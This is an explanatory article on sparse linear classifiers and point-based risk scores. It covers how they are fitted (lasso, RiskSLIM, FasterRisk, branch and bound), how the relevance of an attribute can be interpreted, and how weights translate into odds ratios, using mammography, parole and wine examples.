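# Reading from its weights which attributes a sparse classifier uses

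## What a sparse classifier is and what its weights can be asked

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of two or more classes. It might label a breast lesion "malignant" or "benign", or a loan applicant "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay". Its inputs, called attributes, describe the case, such as a patient's age or the number of times a word occurs in a message. A linear classifier multiplies each attribute by a fixed signed number, the weight, and adds up the products. In a sparse classifier, most attributes have a weight of exactly zero, so a short list of the remaining attributes and their weights gives the entire rule.

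The most familiar sparse classifiers are risk scores, which use small whole-number weights, or points, and a table that converts the total into a probability. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, list uses in intensive care, bail and parole decisions, and lending. They say the scores are popular because a doctor can add up the points without a computer and see how a different input would change the total. CHADS₂, which a panel of experts drew up to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with a heart rhythm disorder, lists its attributes in its name. Congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or over and diabetes count one point each, and a past stroke counts two.

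With a model this short, you can find out which attributes it uses, in one sense of "uses", by reading the list.

### From attributes to a decision

Call the attributes x₁, x₂, …, xₚ and their weights w₁, w₂, …, wₚ. The linear score of a case is

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The intercept w₀ is the score of a case in which every attribute equals zero. Many attributes in risk scores take only the values 0 and 1 (for example, "age 60 or over" is 1 for yes and 0 for no). When all of them do, the score is the intercept plus the weights of the attributes that are present.

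A score can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for two-class problems, connects the two through the log-odds. If p is the probability of the class of interest, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 73% has log-odds of about 1 and 27% of about −1. Logistic regression sets the log-odds equal to the score. Solving for p gives the logistic function,

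p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

which is an S-shaped curve, steepest at a score of zero and nearly flat where the probability approaches 0 or 1.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. Ustun and Rudin give the example of predicting the outcome whenever the risk is at least 60%. The threshold is not among the weights, so two hospitals using the same weights could treat the same patient differently if they chose different thresholds.

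The support of a classifier is the set of attributes with non-zero weights. Its size is a common measure of a linear model's complexity. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) use it alongside a measure of how large the weights are. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, which is one reason to keep the support small. With few attributes, a reader can also see how they work together, which is harder when each has its own chart.

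A typical example from *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a score for the probability that a breast lesion is malignant. Their algorithm fitted the score to the mammography records of biopsy patients, and the score has five attributes in its support.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed margin (a sharply defined edge) | −5 |
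| Spiculated margin (spikes radiating from the edge) | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

The user adds up the points and looks up the risk.

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A 62-year-old with an irregular lesion and a circumscribed margin gets 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 points and a risk of 50.0%. A 45-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion gets −7 points and a risk of 6.0%. The table skips −6 because no combination of the points adds up to it. With a risk threshold of 60%, the score would classify lesions with 4 or more points as malignant. On patients outside the training data, the score had an AUC of 0.853, which roughly means that a randomly chosen malignant lesion has a higher total than a randomly chosen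 benign one about 85% of the time.

The table's risks come from the logistic function. Liu and colleagues add an intercept to the total points and divide by a constant, the multiplier, to get the log-odds. Dividing by the multiplier allows the points to be small whole numbers. The printed risks imply an intercept of −2 and a multiplier of about 3.3, so each point adds about 0.3 to the log-odds. The card is a little coarser than the model because its last column covers every total from 5 upwards but shows the risk for exactly 5. A 62-year-old with an irregular, spiculated lesion scores 9 points, for which the formula gives a risk of about 89% rather than the printed 71.4%.

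### What "the model relies on this attribute" can mean

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts claims such as "this score relies on the spiculated margin" by what would make them false. For each sense in which an attribute can be relevant, it defines exactly what it would mean for the attribute to be irrelevant. People most often confuse the functional, statistical and causal senses.

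In the functional sense, an attribute matters if changing it while holding every other attribute fixed changes the output for at least one case. With a linear score, the score changes by the attribute's weight times the change in the attribute. A spiculated margin, for example, adds 2 points to any lesion's score, whatever the lesion's shape or the patient's age.

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between an attribute being irrelevant everywhere, being irrelevant near one case, and having zero slope at a single point. These can differ for a curved function, which can be flat in one place and steep in another, but for a linear score they are all equivalent to a weight of zero. Whether an attribute affects the output can still depend on whether "output" means the probability or the decision. At a threshold of 60%, a lesion with 9 points would count as malignant with or without its spiculated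 margin, so for that patient the attribute changes the probability but not the decision.

In the statistical sense, the claim is that lesions with spiculated margins are malignant more often, or less often, than other lesions. This is a claim about patients, so it would be true or false even if nobody had fitted a classifier, and it could be true of biopsy patients but false of another group. The claim can mean that the attribute is informative on its own or that it is informative beyond everything else on record. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) illustrates the difference with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or which ones the best possible prediction needs. If a biomarker associated with the disease duplicates another, the best possible prediction is just as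 accurate without it.

The causal claim is that intervening on the attribute would change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues define this by comparing the distribution of the outcome after someone sets the attribute to one value with its distribution after someone sets it to another. Merely observing cases with those values is not enough. The spiculated margin almost certainly fails this test, because the spikes result from the way some tumours grow, and smoothing them would not make a tumour benign. *Feature salience* (2026) describes several ways an attribute and an outcome can become associated. The attribute may cause the outcome, as a genetic mutation can raise the risk of a disease. The outcome may cause the attribute, as when a disease alters the anatomy that shows up in a scan. Or both may have a common cause that nobody recorded. Machine-learning models typically cannot distinguish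 these cases, so people who know the field have to do it.

The weights show directly whether the functional claim is true, but not whether the statistical and causal claims are. A zero weight does not show that an attribute is unrelated to the outcome. If two attributes carry the same information, a sparse classifier needs only one of them, and the other can get a zero weight however closely it tracks the outcome. A non-zero weight does not prove a relation either, because an attribute with no link of its own to the outcome can get one by cancelling noise in another attribute (statisticians call it a suppressor). Raskutti and colleagues set out conditions under which the three claims agree. But dependence between attributes, redundancy and confounding can all make them disagree, and nobody can rule those out by looking at the weights.

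Which sense matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main ways to compute Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the attributes. The paper presents the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. It tests both on a credit-risk problem and a biology problem, and a different one did better in each. This seems right, because a rejected applicant wants to know what the lender's formula did with the application, while a biologist is interested mainly in the organism.

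### From parole points to readable models

Point scores are older than the statistical methods that now produce them. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess analysed the records of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) recounts that he sorted the parolees by 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates, and gave each man one point for every category he belonged to whose members had violated parole less often than average. In the original table, for 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 to 21 points had violated parole, against 76% of those with 2 to 4 points. Illinois began using the method in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) described the result as a risk rating for every man who came up for parole, and said the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense.

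Critics objected almost at once that every item counted the same. Schuessler reports, however, that when George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores in a study of 1,192 Minnesota cases, they ranked the parolees in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 items predicted just as well as the original 21, and the Illinois State Prison switched to a 12-item table. Weak predictive power was a bigger problem. Across 22 published tables, the average reduction in error compared with simply applying the overall violation rate was only 16%.

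Burgess took his probabilities straight from counts of past cases. Such probabilities now come from the logistic function. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) traces this function to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who used it in the 1830s and 1840s to describe population growth. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, proposed it in 1944 for experiments that relate a dose to survival or death, and coined the word "logit" for the log-odds. Around 1960 David Cox and others began to develop it into a general method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several attributes at once.

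Ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every attribute a nonzero weight. Statisticians could already select a subset of attributes, but small changes in the data could produce a very different subset. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed a steadier method, the lasso, which caps the sum of the absolute weights and so tends to set some of them to exactly zero. The method was meant both to improve prediction and to produce models that people could interpret. On data from men with prostate cancer, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements.

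By the time of Rudin's 2018 paper, courts and hospitals were using models that nobody could read, either because they were too complicated or because a company kept them secret. Researchers had responded with tools that explain such models after the fact, usually by building a separate, simpler model that approximates the original's outputs. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, one could discard the original and use the explanation instead. A sparse classifier can be read directly, since its list of weights is the model.

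An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still use different attributes from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that contains race can mimic one that does not. The weight on race in ProPublica's model therefore could not establish that COMPAS used race in the functional sense. COMPAS scores could still differ between racial groups, and Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, forbids this statistical kind of dependence.

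The case for readable models would be much weaker if they predicted worse than opaque ones. Rudin argues that they do not generally predict worse, at least on tables of meaningful attributes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. She also says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires an opaque model. This is one researcher's experience, though a broad one, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Guidotti and colleagues, who also favour readable models, wrote in 2025 that people still often have to choose between a readable model with limited performance and an opaque one.

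Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version of this rule would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. Both versions assume that someone has seriously tried to build a readable model, which can be harder than it looks. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers tends to give inaccurate scores, and finding the best whole-number weights directly is computationally hard.

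## Fitting a classifier that uses few attributes

Fitting a classifier means choosing weights whose predictions match past cases well. Ordinary logistic regression drops almost no attributes because an extra one nearly always improves the match slightly, if only by chance. Using fewer attributes requires a different definition of the best weights, which can either include a penalty that grows with the size of the weights or limit how many weights may differ from zero.

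### How the L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Logistic regression measures disagreement with the logistic loss. The loss of a case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class the case turned out to have. It is 0.11 if the model gave that class 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The L1 method looks for the weights that minimise

average loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

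where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. The intercept usually carries no penalty. This is the lasso in another form, since a cap on the sum of absolute weights and a price on that sum lead to the same models.

To see why some weights end up at exactly zero, take an attribute j whose weight is zero and consider a tiny change to it. In either direction, the penalty rises by λ per unit of weight. In the better of the two directions, the average loss falls by |gⱼ| per unit, where

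gⱼ = average over all cases of (yᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢⱼ

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i belongs to the class of interest and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the model's current probability for that case, and xᵢⱼ is the case's value on attribute j. The difference yᵢ − pᵢ is the model's error, so gⱼ is far from zero when the attribute tends to be high either where the model's probabilities are too low or where they are too high. The weight stays at zero exactly when |gⱼ| ≤ λ.

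Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a certain symptom. Twelve of the 20 have the disease, but a model that gives the symptom zero weight assigns the 20 probabilities of disease that add up to 7. Then g is (12 − 7)/100 = 0.05. The symptom's weight stays at zero if λ is 0.07, even though the symptom carries information that the model lacks, but becomes positive if λ is 0.04.

Penalizing the squares of the weights, which statisticians call ridge regression, makes the weights smaller without removing them. The square of a very small number is negligible, so moving a weight slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. Any attribute with even a slight relation to the errors therefore gets a nonzero weight.

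In one simple case, a formula gives the penalised weights directly. If the loss is the squared error and the attributes are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the method can treat each weight separately. Call z the best weight without a penalty. The best weight with the penalty minimises ½(w − z)² + λ|w|, and the solution is the soft-threshold formula:

w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

Every weight moves towards zero by λ, and any weight that would cross zero stops there. With λ = 0.5, four weights change as follows.

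| Weight without penalty | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with L1 penalty | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

For the third attribute, keeping the weight at 0.3 would add 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the penalty, while setting it to zero worsens the fit by only ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. The two remaining weights have also changed, and the first is now five times the size of the second, up from 2.5 times.

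For logistic regression, no such formula gives all the weights at once, because each gⱼ depends on every weight in the model. Software instead applies the formula repeatedly. A common method, coordinate descent, updates one weight at a time by approximating the loss near that weight's current value with a parabola and then applying the soft threshold. It cycles through the weights until they stop changing.

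The units of the attributes affect the result. In a well-known set of wine measurements, alcohol runs from about 11% to 15%, while proline, an amino acid, runs from 278 to 1,680 milligrams per litre. One milligram of proline makes hardly any difference to a prediction, so proline's weight is tiny and the penalty barely affects it. The usual remedy is to standardise each attribute first by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

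If two attributes are exact copies, the model can put all the weight on either one or split it between them without changing the loss or the L1 penalty, so which of them appear in the list of attributes used depends on the software. If they are correlated but not identical, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other. The elastic net adds a small ridge penalty, which favours splitting the weight because two weights of 0.5 have squares that sum to 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. Correlated attributes then tend to enter the list together, which makes it longer.

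### Choosing the strength of the penalty

When λ exceeds the largest |gⱼ| of a model that has only an intercept, every weight is zero. As λ falls from there, attributes enter the model, and occasionally one leaves again. The person fitting the model has to decide where to stop, usually by cross-validation:

1. Divide the training cases at random into, say, five parts.
2. For each value of λ on a grid, fit the model to four parts and compute its average loss on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served once as the test.
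3. Average the five losses for each λ and choose the λ with the lowest average.
4. Fit the model again to all the training cases with that λ.

Cross-validation picks the λ with the lowest loss. A few useless attributes with small weights do little harm to prediction, so the resulting list is often longer than it needs to be. Many analysts prefer the largest λ whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest, which gives a shorter list at almost the same measured loss. Either way, analysts should measure the accuracy they report on cases they did not use to choose λ.

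Arafat, Tasmin and Poudel (2025) tried several penalty strengths on the wine data, which give 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 Italian wines of three varieties. For each variety, they fitted one classifier to tell it from the other two. Their software expresses the strength as C, the reciprocal of λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. At C = 1 the classifiers kept most of the 13 attributes, at 0.5 they kept six to eight, and at 0.1 four to six. Below 0.05, some classifiers lost every attribute and put all wines in the same class. The researchers chose 0.1 because they wanted clearly sparse models. Their results therefore show the effects of a strong penalty, and cross-validation, which they did not use to choose C, might have selected a weaker one.

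### Shrinkage

For an attribute in the support, the best penalised weight lies where |gⱼ| equals λ, so the weight stops growing at a point where further growth would still improve the fit. The L1 penalty therefore shortens the list of attributes and makes the remaining weights smaller than they would be without the penalty. This second effect, called shrinkage, was drastic in the wine study.

| Variety | Attribute | Size of weight without penalty | Size of weight with L1 penalty |
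|---|---|---|---|
| Barolo | Alcalinity of ash | 6.71 | 0.02 |
| Barolo | Proline | 6.55 | 1.35 |
| Barolo | OD280/OD315 (a light-absorption ratio) | 5.32 | 0 |
| Grignolino | Colour intensity | 16.50 | 0.89 |
| Barbera | Flavanoids | 5.22 | 0.74 |

Without a penalty, the alcalinity of ash (how alkaline the wine's mineral residue is) had the largest weight in the Barolo classifier, just ahead of proline. With the penalty, it stayed in the support, but its weight was close to zero. Colour intensity stayed in first place in the Grignolino classifier, but flavanoids overtook it in the Barbera classifier. The relative ranking of attributes therefore did not always survive shrinkage, although Arafat and colleagues conclude that it does. If the attributes had been uncorrelated, soft thresholding would have lowered all the weights by the same amount and kept their order. These chemical measurements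 are correlated, so once proline is in the model, there may be little left for alcalinity to explain.

But the unpenalised numbers are a poor benchmark. All three unpenalised classifiers put every training wine in the right class. When that is possible, logistic regression has no finite best weights, because doubling them all makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss further. The 6.71 may only be the value at which the software stopped. The penalty did shrink the weights, but we can't tell from the table how far below their proper values they ended up.

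A common fix is to use the L1 penalty only to choose the attributes, then refit the classifier on those attributes with no penalty or a weak ridge penalty. This removes most of the shrinkage from the final weights, but the choice of attributes still comes from a fit with shrunken weights.

### Limiting the number of attributes directly

The alternative is to count the non-zero weights, a count called the L0 norm. We then minimise the loss using at most k attributes, or minimise the loss plus a fixed penalty for each attribute used. A weight of 5 counts the same as a weight of 0.1, so this method does not shrink the weights of the attributes it selects.

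The drawback is the amount of searching. There are 1,287 ways to choose five attributes out of 13, and a computer can try them all. There are about 75 million ways to choose five out of 100, and about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten out of 500. The L1 penalty avoids the search because its objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so small downhill steps lead to the best solution. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) describes this kind of substitution as turning intractable problems into solvable ones. Better algorithms and hardware have since made many of the original counting problems solvable too.

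Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model) was an early method of this kind for point scores. As Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, summarise it, SLIM chooses whole-number weights from a fixed range to minimise

share of cases misclassified + λ₀ × (number of non-zero weights) + λ₁ × (sum of absolute weights)

The last term can be very small. Doubling all the points and the threshold changes no decisions, so without that term the points 2, 4 and −2 would be as good as 1, 2 and −1. The user can add rules, such as allowing the model to contain one of two attributes but not both. Ustun and Rudin reported solving a problem with 1,922 cases in under ten minutes.

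Because SLIM counts mistakes, it produces a yes-or-no classifier for one threshold. It gives no probabilities, and its scores may rank cases poorly away from that threshold. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed for risk scores, replaces the count of mistakes with the logistic loss:

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

The weights must again be whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. The constant C₀ is the largest increase in average loss that the method allows in order to remove one attribute. The user can also set C₀ close to zero and impose a maximum number of attributes. To find how many attributes are worth including, the user can repeat the fit with a maximum of one, two, three and so on, and compare the results by cross-validation.

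RiskSLIM uses the fact that a tangent to a bowl-shaped curve never rises above the curve. The algorithm starts with a crude approximation of the loss, finds the whole-number weights that minimize it, and refines the approximation with a tangent to the true loss at those weights. Each tangent, or cut, brings the approximation closer to the loss from below. The approximation's minimum is a lower bound on the loss any score could achieve, and the best score found so far gives an upper bound on the lowest possible loss. When the two bounds meet, the algorithm has proved that no better score exists.

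The plain method becomes slow because every cut makes the next whole-number problem harder. On synthetic data with 50,000 cases and 20 attributes, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor solution after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version adds cuts during a single search, without solving each approximate problem completely. On the same data, it came within 10% of the best objective value in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours.

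A proof of optimality is also useful when the score fits the data badly. Someone who selects attributes by hand, fits a logistic regression and rounds the coefficients cannot tell whether the procedure or the requirements caused the poor fit. If a score is proven to be the best possible with at most five attributes and small whole-number weights, a bad fit means those requirements are too strict. The same holds for more elaborate requirements, such as using at most three age thresholds.

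### From weights to whole-number points

Rounding L1 weights works badly as a way to get a point score, although it seems much easier. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model whose largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounded to the nearest whole number, they become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first attribute now counts no more than the second, and the last three drop out, which takes 0.85 off the log-odds of a case that has all three.

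Multiplying the weights by a constant before rounding preserves more detail. If 5 is the largest number of points allowed, the largest multiplier is 5/1.45, or about 3.45. It turns the six weights into 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points. Dividing the total by 3.45 then gives log-odds close to the original. But there are infinitely many multipliers, and none of them undoes the shrinkage in the L1 weights. Adjusting an L1 penalty to get a particular number of attributes is also hard. On the mammography data, two of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, which round penalised weights, produced no score with exactly ten attributes.

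The FasterRisk algorithm has three steps. The first is a beam search, which adds attributes to the model one at a time while keeping several candidate models. For every attribute not yet in the model, the algorithm finds the best weight with the other weights held fixed. It then takes the ten most promising additions and refits all the weights for each. The next round extends each of these models in the same way and keeps the ten best results. The search is fast because it assumes that a good model with five attributes contains a good model with four. This is often true, but the search could miss two attributes that help only in combination.

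The second step collects alternatives to the best model. The algorithm removes one attribute from that model, tries others in its place, refits the weights, and keeps any model whose loss is at most 30% higher than the best model's. The user can then choose the model that makes most sense to an expert, or check whether an attribute is replaceable. For the breast-lesion score described earlier, one alternative replaces the oval-shape attribute with a second age threshold, 45 or over. Its AUC on new patients is 0.859, slightly above the original's 0.853.

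Finally, the algorithm scales and rounds the weights. For each model in the pool, it tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that brings the largest weight to 5. It rounds one weight at a time, choosing the weight and the direction so that the new error offsets the errors already made. For example, after rounding one weight up, it may round another down if the two attributes often occur together. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much this rounding can increase the loss. The algorithm keeps the multiplier with the lowest loss for each model, so a pool of 50 models yields 50 point scores.

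On six datasets, FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM and several methods based on rounding. Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per problem. It finished on the small mammography dataset, but it ran out of time with more than two attributes on the COMPAS data and with more than one on a set of credit applications from the company FICO. FasterRisk still had a higher AUC when RiskSLIM was given an hour. Part of FasterRisk's advantage comes from the multipliers, since whole numbers divided by 3.3 can approximate the ideal weights more closely than whole numbers alone. But FasterRisk does not prove that its score is the best possible.

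### Proving that no better model exists

Branch and bound can supply such a proof without trying every combination. The algorithm picks an attribute and splits the problem into two cases, one that allows the attribute and one that excludes it. It keeps splitting each case on further attributes, producing a tree of partial selections. For each partial selection, it computes a lower bound on the loss of every model that fits it. If that bound is no lower than the loss of the best model found so far, the algorithm discards the branch. When no branches remain, the best model found is optimal.

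In earlier programs, a graphics processor (GPU) computed the bounds for one partial selection at a time. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process thousands at once. An ordinary processor keeps track of the tree, while the GPU computes the bounds, searches for good complete models and picks the attribute for the next split. The table gives some of their results for logistic regression on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

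| Data | Cases | Attributes | Maximum in model | Partial selections examined | Time to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 3,865 | 101 seconds |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 742,719 | 474 seconds |
| Synthetic | 500 | 500 | 10 | 3,763,479 | 72 minutes |
| DOROTHEA (drug discovery) | 2,300 | 89,989 | 5 | 11 | 34 seconds |
| DOROTHEA | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 15,873 | 37 minutes |

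The smallest synthetic problem took longest because it also had the fewest cases. With only 500 cases and strongly correlated attributes, many models fit almost equally well, so the algorithm could discard fewer branches early. Two leading commercial solvers and the earlier GPU program failed to finish that problem within three hours. The commercial solvers ran on eight ordinary processor cores, so part of the difference comes from hardware. On the easiest DOROTHEA problem, the earlier GPU program was faster, at 19 seconds, because there were too few partial selections to fill a batch.

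The proof shows that the algorithm did not miss a better model under Liu and Lodi's objective, which is the logistic loss on the training data plus a ridge penalty, with a limit on the size of each weight. Their weights are real numbers, so someone who wants a point score still has to round them, and the proof does not cover the rounded score. The proof also does not show that the selected attributes would be the best choice on another sample of cases.

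### Relevance without a sign

Some methods give each attribute a non-negative relevance, and analysts often compute such numbers from signed weights too. Arafat and colleagues add up the absolute weights of each attribute across their three unpenalised wine classifiers, and colour intensity comes first with 23.83. This total combines weights of −16.50 for Grignolino, +7.02 for Barbera and one of magnitude 0.31 for Barolo. Adding absolute values discards the signs, which show that a deep colour counts against Grignolino and in favour of Barbera.

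Automatic relevance determination is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it with the data. Each weight wⱼ starts with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, with its own variance vⱼ. In the fit, this acts like a ridge penalty of wⱼ²/(2vⱼ), with a different strength for each attribute. The method chooses the variances that make the observed classes most probable, averaged over the weight distributions those variances define. If an attribute does not help predict the class, its variance shrinks towards zero, and so does its weight. The variance is the attribute's relevance, and it limits how far the weight can be from zero in either direction.

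In a linear classifier, the sign is not lost, because the fitted weight still has one and can appear beside the relevance. In a neural network, one variance can control all the connections that lead out of an input. Some of these connections may raise the output and others lower it, so there may be no single sign to report.

Relevance learning vector quantisation works with typical examples, or prototypes. Each class has one or more, and a new case gets the class of the nearest prototype. The distance from a case x to a prototype m is

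d(x, m) = r₁(x₁ − m₁)² + r₂(x₂ − m₂)² + … + rₚ(xₚ − mₚ)²

where the relevances r₁ to rₚ are never negative and add up to 1. During training, the algorithm moves the prototypes and adjusts the relevances. It raises the relevance of attributes on which cases lie close to a prototype of their own class and far from those of other classes. Squaring the differences removes their direction, so a relevance of 0.6 for age could belong to a model in which risk rises with age or to one in which it falls.

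With a single prototype for each of two classes, one can recover the sign. Let a be the prototype of the class of interest and b the other. Subtracting the distance to a from the distance to b gives a linear score in which attribute j has the weight

2rⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

If age has a relevance of 0.6 and standardised prototype values of 0.5 for malignant and −0.4 for benign lesions, its weight is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.08, so greater age shifts the classification towards malignant. With several prototypes per class, the direction of an attribute's effect can change from one region of the data to another, and a single list of signed weights no longer describes the model.

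Publishing only the relevances makes the model much harder to check. A doctor who sees that age has a relevance of 0.6 can agree that age matters, but cannot tell whether the model has its effect backwards. Nor can anyone compute a score from the relevances alone. A report on such a model should therefore include the prototypes, or the signed weights where they exist.

### What sparsity costs in accuracy

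In the wine study, Arafat and colleagues compared sparse and full classifiers by testing both on 36 wines they had set aside.

| Classifier | Attributes kept, out of 13 | Accuracy with all attributes | Accuracy with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barolo or not | 4 | 97.22% | 94.44% |
| Grignolino or not | 6 | 97.22% | 88.89% |
| Barbera or not | 5 | 100% | 97.22% |
| Average | 5 | 98.15% | 93.52% |

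They consider dropping more than half of the attributes worth an average loss of 4.63 percentage points in accuracy. The loss is hard to measure with so few wines, since a single mistake lowers a classifier's accuracy by 2.78 points. The Grignolino classifier went from one mistake to four, and the other two made one more mistake each. The strong penalty also shrank the remaining weights, which may have caused some of the mistakes instead of the missing attributes.

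The saving is also smaller than the study reports. To assign a wine to one of the three varieties, a laboratory has to run all three classifiers. Their lists of attributes differ, and together they use nine of the 13. At the study's assumed price of $10 per chemical measurement, that would cost $90 per wine, compared with $130 for all 13. The study puts the cost at $50 because the sparse classifiers use five attributes on average.

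Other researchers find that using few attributes often reduces performance only slightly. Marcinkevičs and Vogt share Rudin's doubt that readable models generally predict worse. They cite work on falling rule lists, whose developers report that the loss in performance is often minor. These are short lists of if-then rules in order of decreasing risk. Marcinkevičs and Vogt also cite a study of pneumonia patients in which readable models did as well as opaque ones. But the readable models in that study give each attribute, and some pairs of attributes, its own curve, so they aren't necessarily sparse. The shortened parole table and the three-rule list described earlier are better evidence on sparsity itself, since they did about as well as much longer models.

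The fitting method also matters. Liu and colleagues compared methods under the same limit on the number of attributes, and FasterRisk beat those based on penalised and rounded weights by a wide margin on the COMPAS and FICO data, where many attributes are strongly correlated. Someone who had tried only the weaker methods might have blamed sparsity for poor results that came from shrinkage and rounding.

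Sparsity becomes expensive when many attributes each carry a little separate information. A constructed example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a case has 100 attributes, all following the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, and that its class depends only on whether their sum is positive. A classifier with all 100 attributes is always right. A classifier that adds up only ten of them is right with probability

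½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the sum of the ten and the sum of the 100. If the attributes are independent, ρ is 0.32 and the sparse classifier is right only 60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. If every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.9, ρ is 0.995 and the accuracy is about 97%. In both cases the sparse classifier ignores 90 attributes that affect the class, but in the second case the ten it keeps carry nearly all of their information.

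Medical, criminal and financial records often contain several versions of the same fact, such as age in years and age over 60, or arrests and convictions. In an image, the evidence is spread over thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone. This difference may explain much of why Rudin disagrees with Guidotti and colleagues about whether readable models predict worse.

The sequence of fits that Ustun and Rudin propose for choosing a model's size also shows how much accuracy is lost by using few attributes on a particular dataset. If the cross-validated loss stops falling after five attributes, adding more would improve the model little. If it is still falling at 30, a five-attribute score is less accurate than a longer one, and its developers should report by how much.

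## Reading the sign and size of each weight

A weight is the change in the log-odds of the class of interest when its attribute rises by one unit and every other attribute stays the same. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) expresses this as a difference between two cases that differ only in attribute j:

wⱼ = log-odds(…, xⱼ + 1, …) − log-odds(…, xⱼ, …)

The other terms of the score cancel in the subtraction, so the difference is the same for every case. Few people think in log-odds, so reports often give the odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the weight. One more unit of the attribute multiplies the odds by this ratio. A weight of zero gives an odds ratio of 1, and a negative weight gives one below 1.

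### One unit, everything else fixed

On the breast-lesion score that Liu and colleagues fitted, going from 2 points to 3 raises the risk from 50.0% to 57.6%, which takes the odds from 1 to about 1.36. Each additional point multiplies the odds by the same factor, because it adds 0.305 to the log-odds.

| Attribute | Points | Change in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +4 | +1.22 | 3.4 |
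| Age 60 or over | +3 | +0.92 | 2.5 |
| Spiculated margin | +2 | +0.61 | 1.8 |
| Oval shape | −2 | −0.61 | 0.54 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −1.53 | 0.22 |

Because points add, their odds ratios multiply. A patient over 60 with an irregular, circumscribed lesion has 3.4 × 0.22 × 2.5, or about 1.8 times, the odds of a patient with none of the five attributes. Odds ratios below 1 are easy to underestimate. A circumscribed margin has the largest effect on the card because its ratio of 0.22 divides the odds by 4.6, a bigger change than multiplying them by 3.4.

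An odds ratio of 3.4 means that the odds of cancer, not the risk, are 3.4 times as high with an irregular shape. If the risk is 35.2% without an irregular shape, it is 64.8% with one, which is 1.8 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks only when the outcome is rare. For instance, a risk of 1% would rise to 3.3%.

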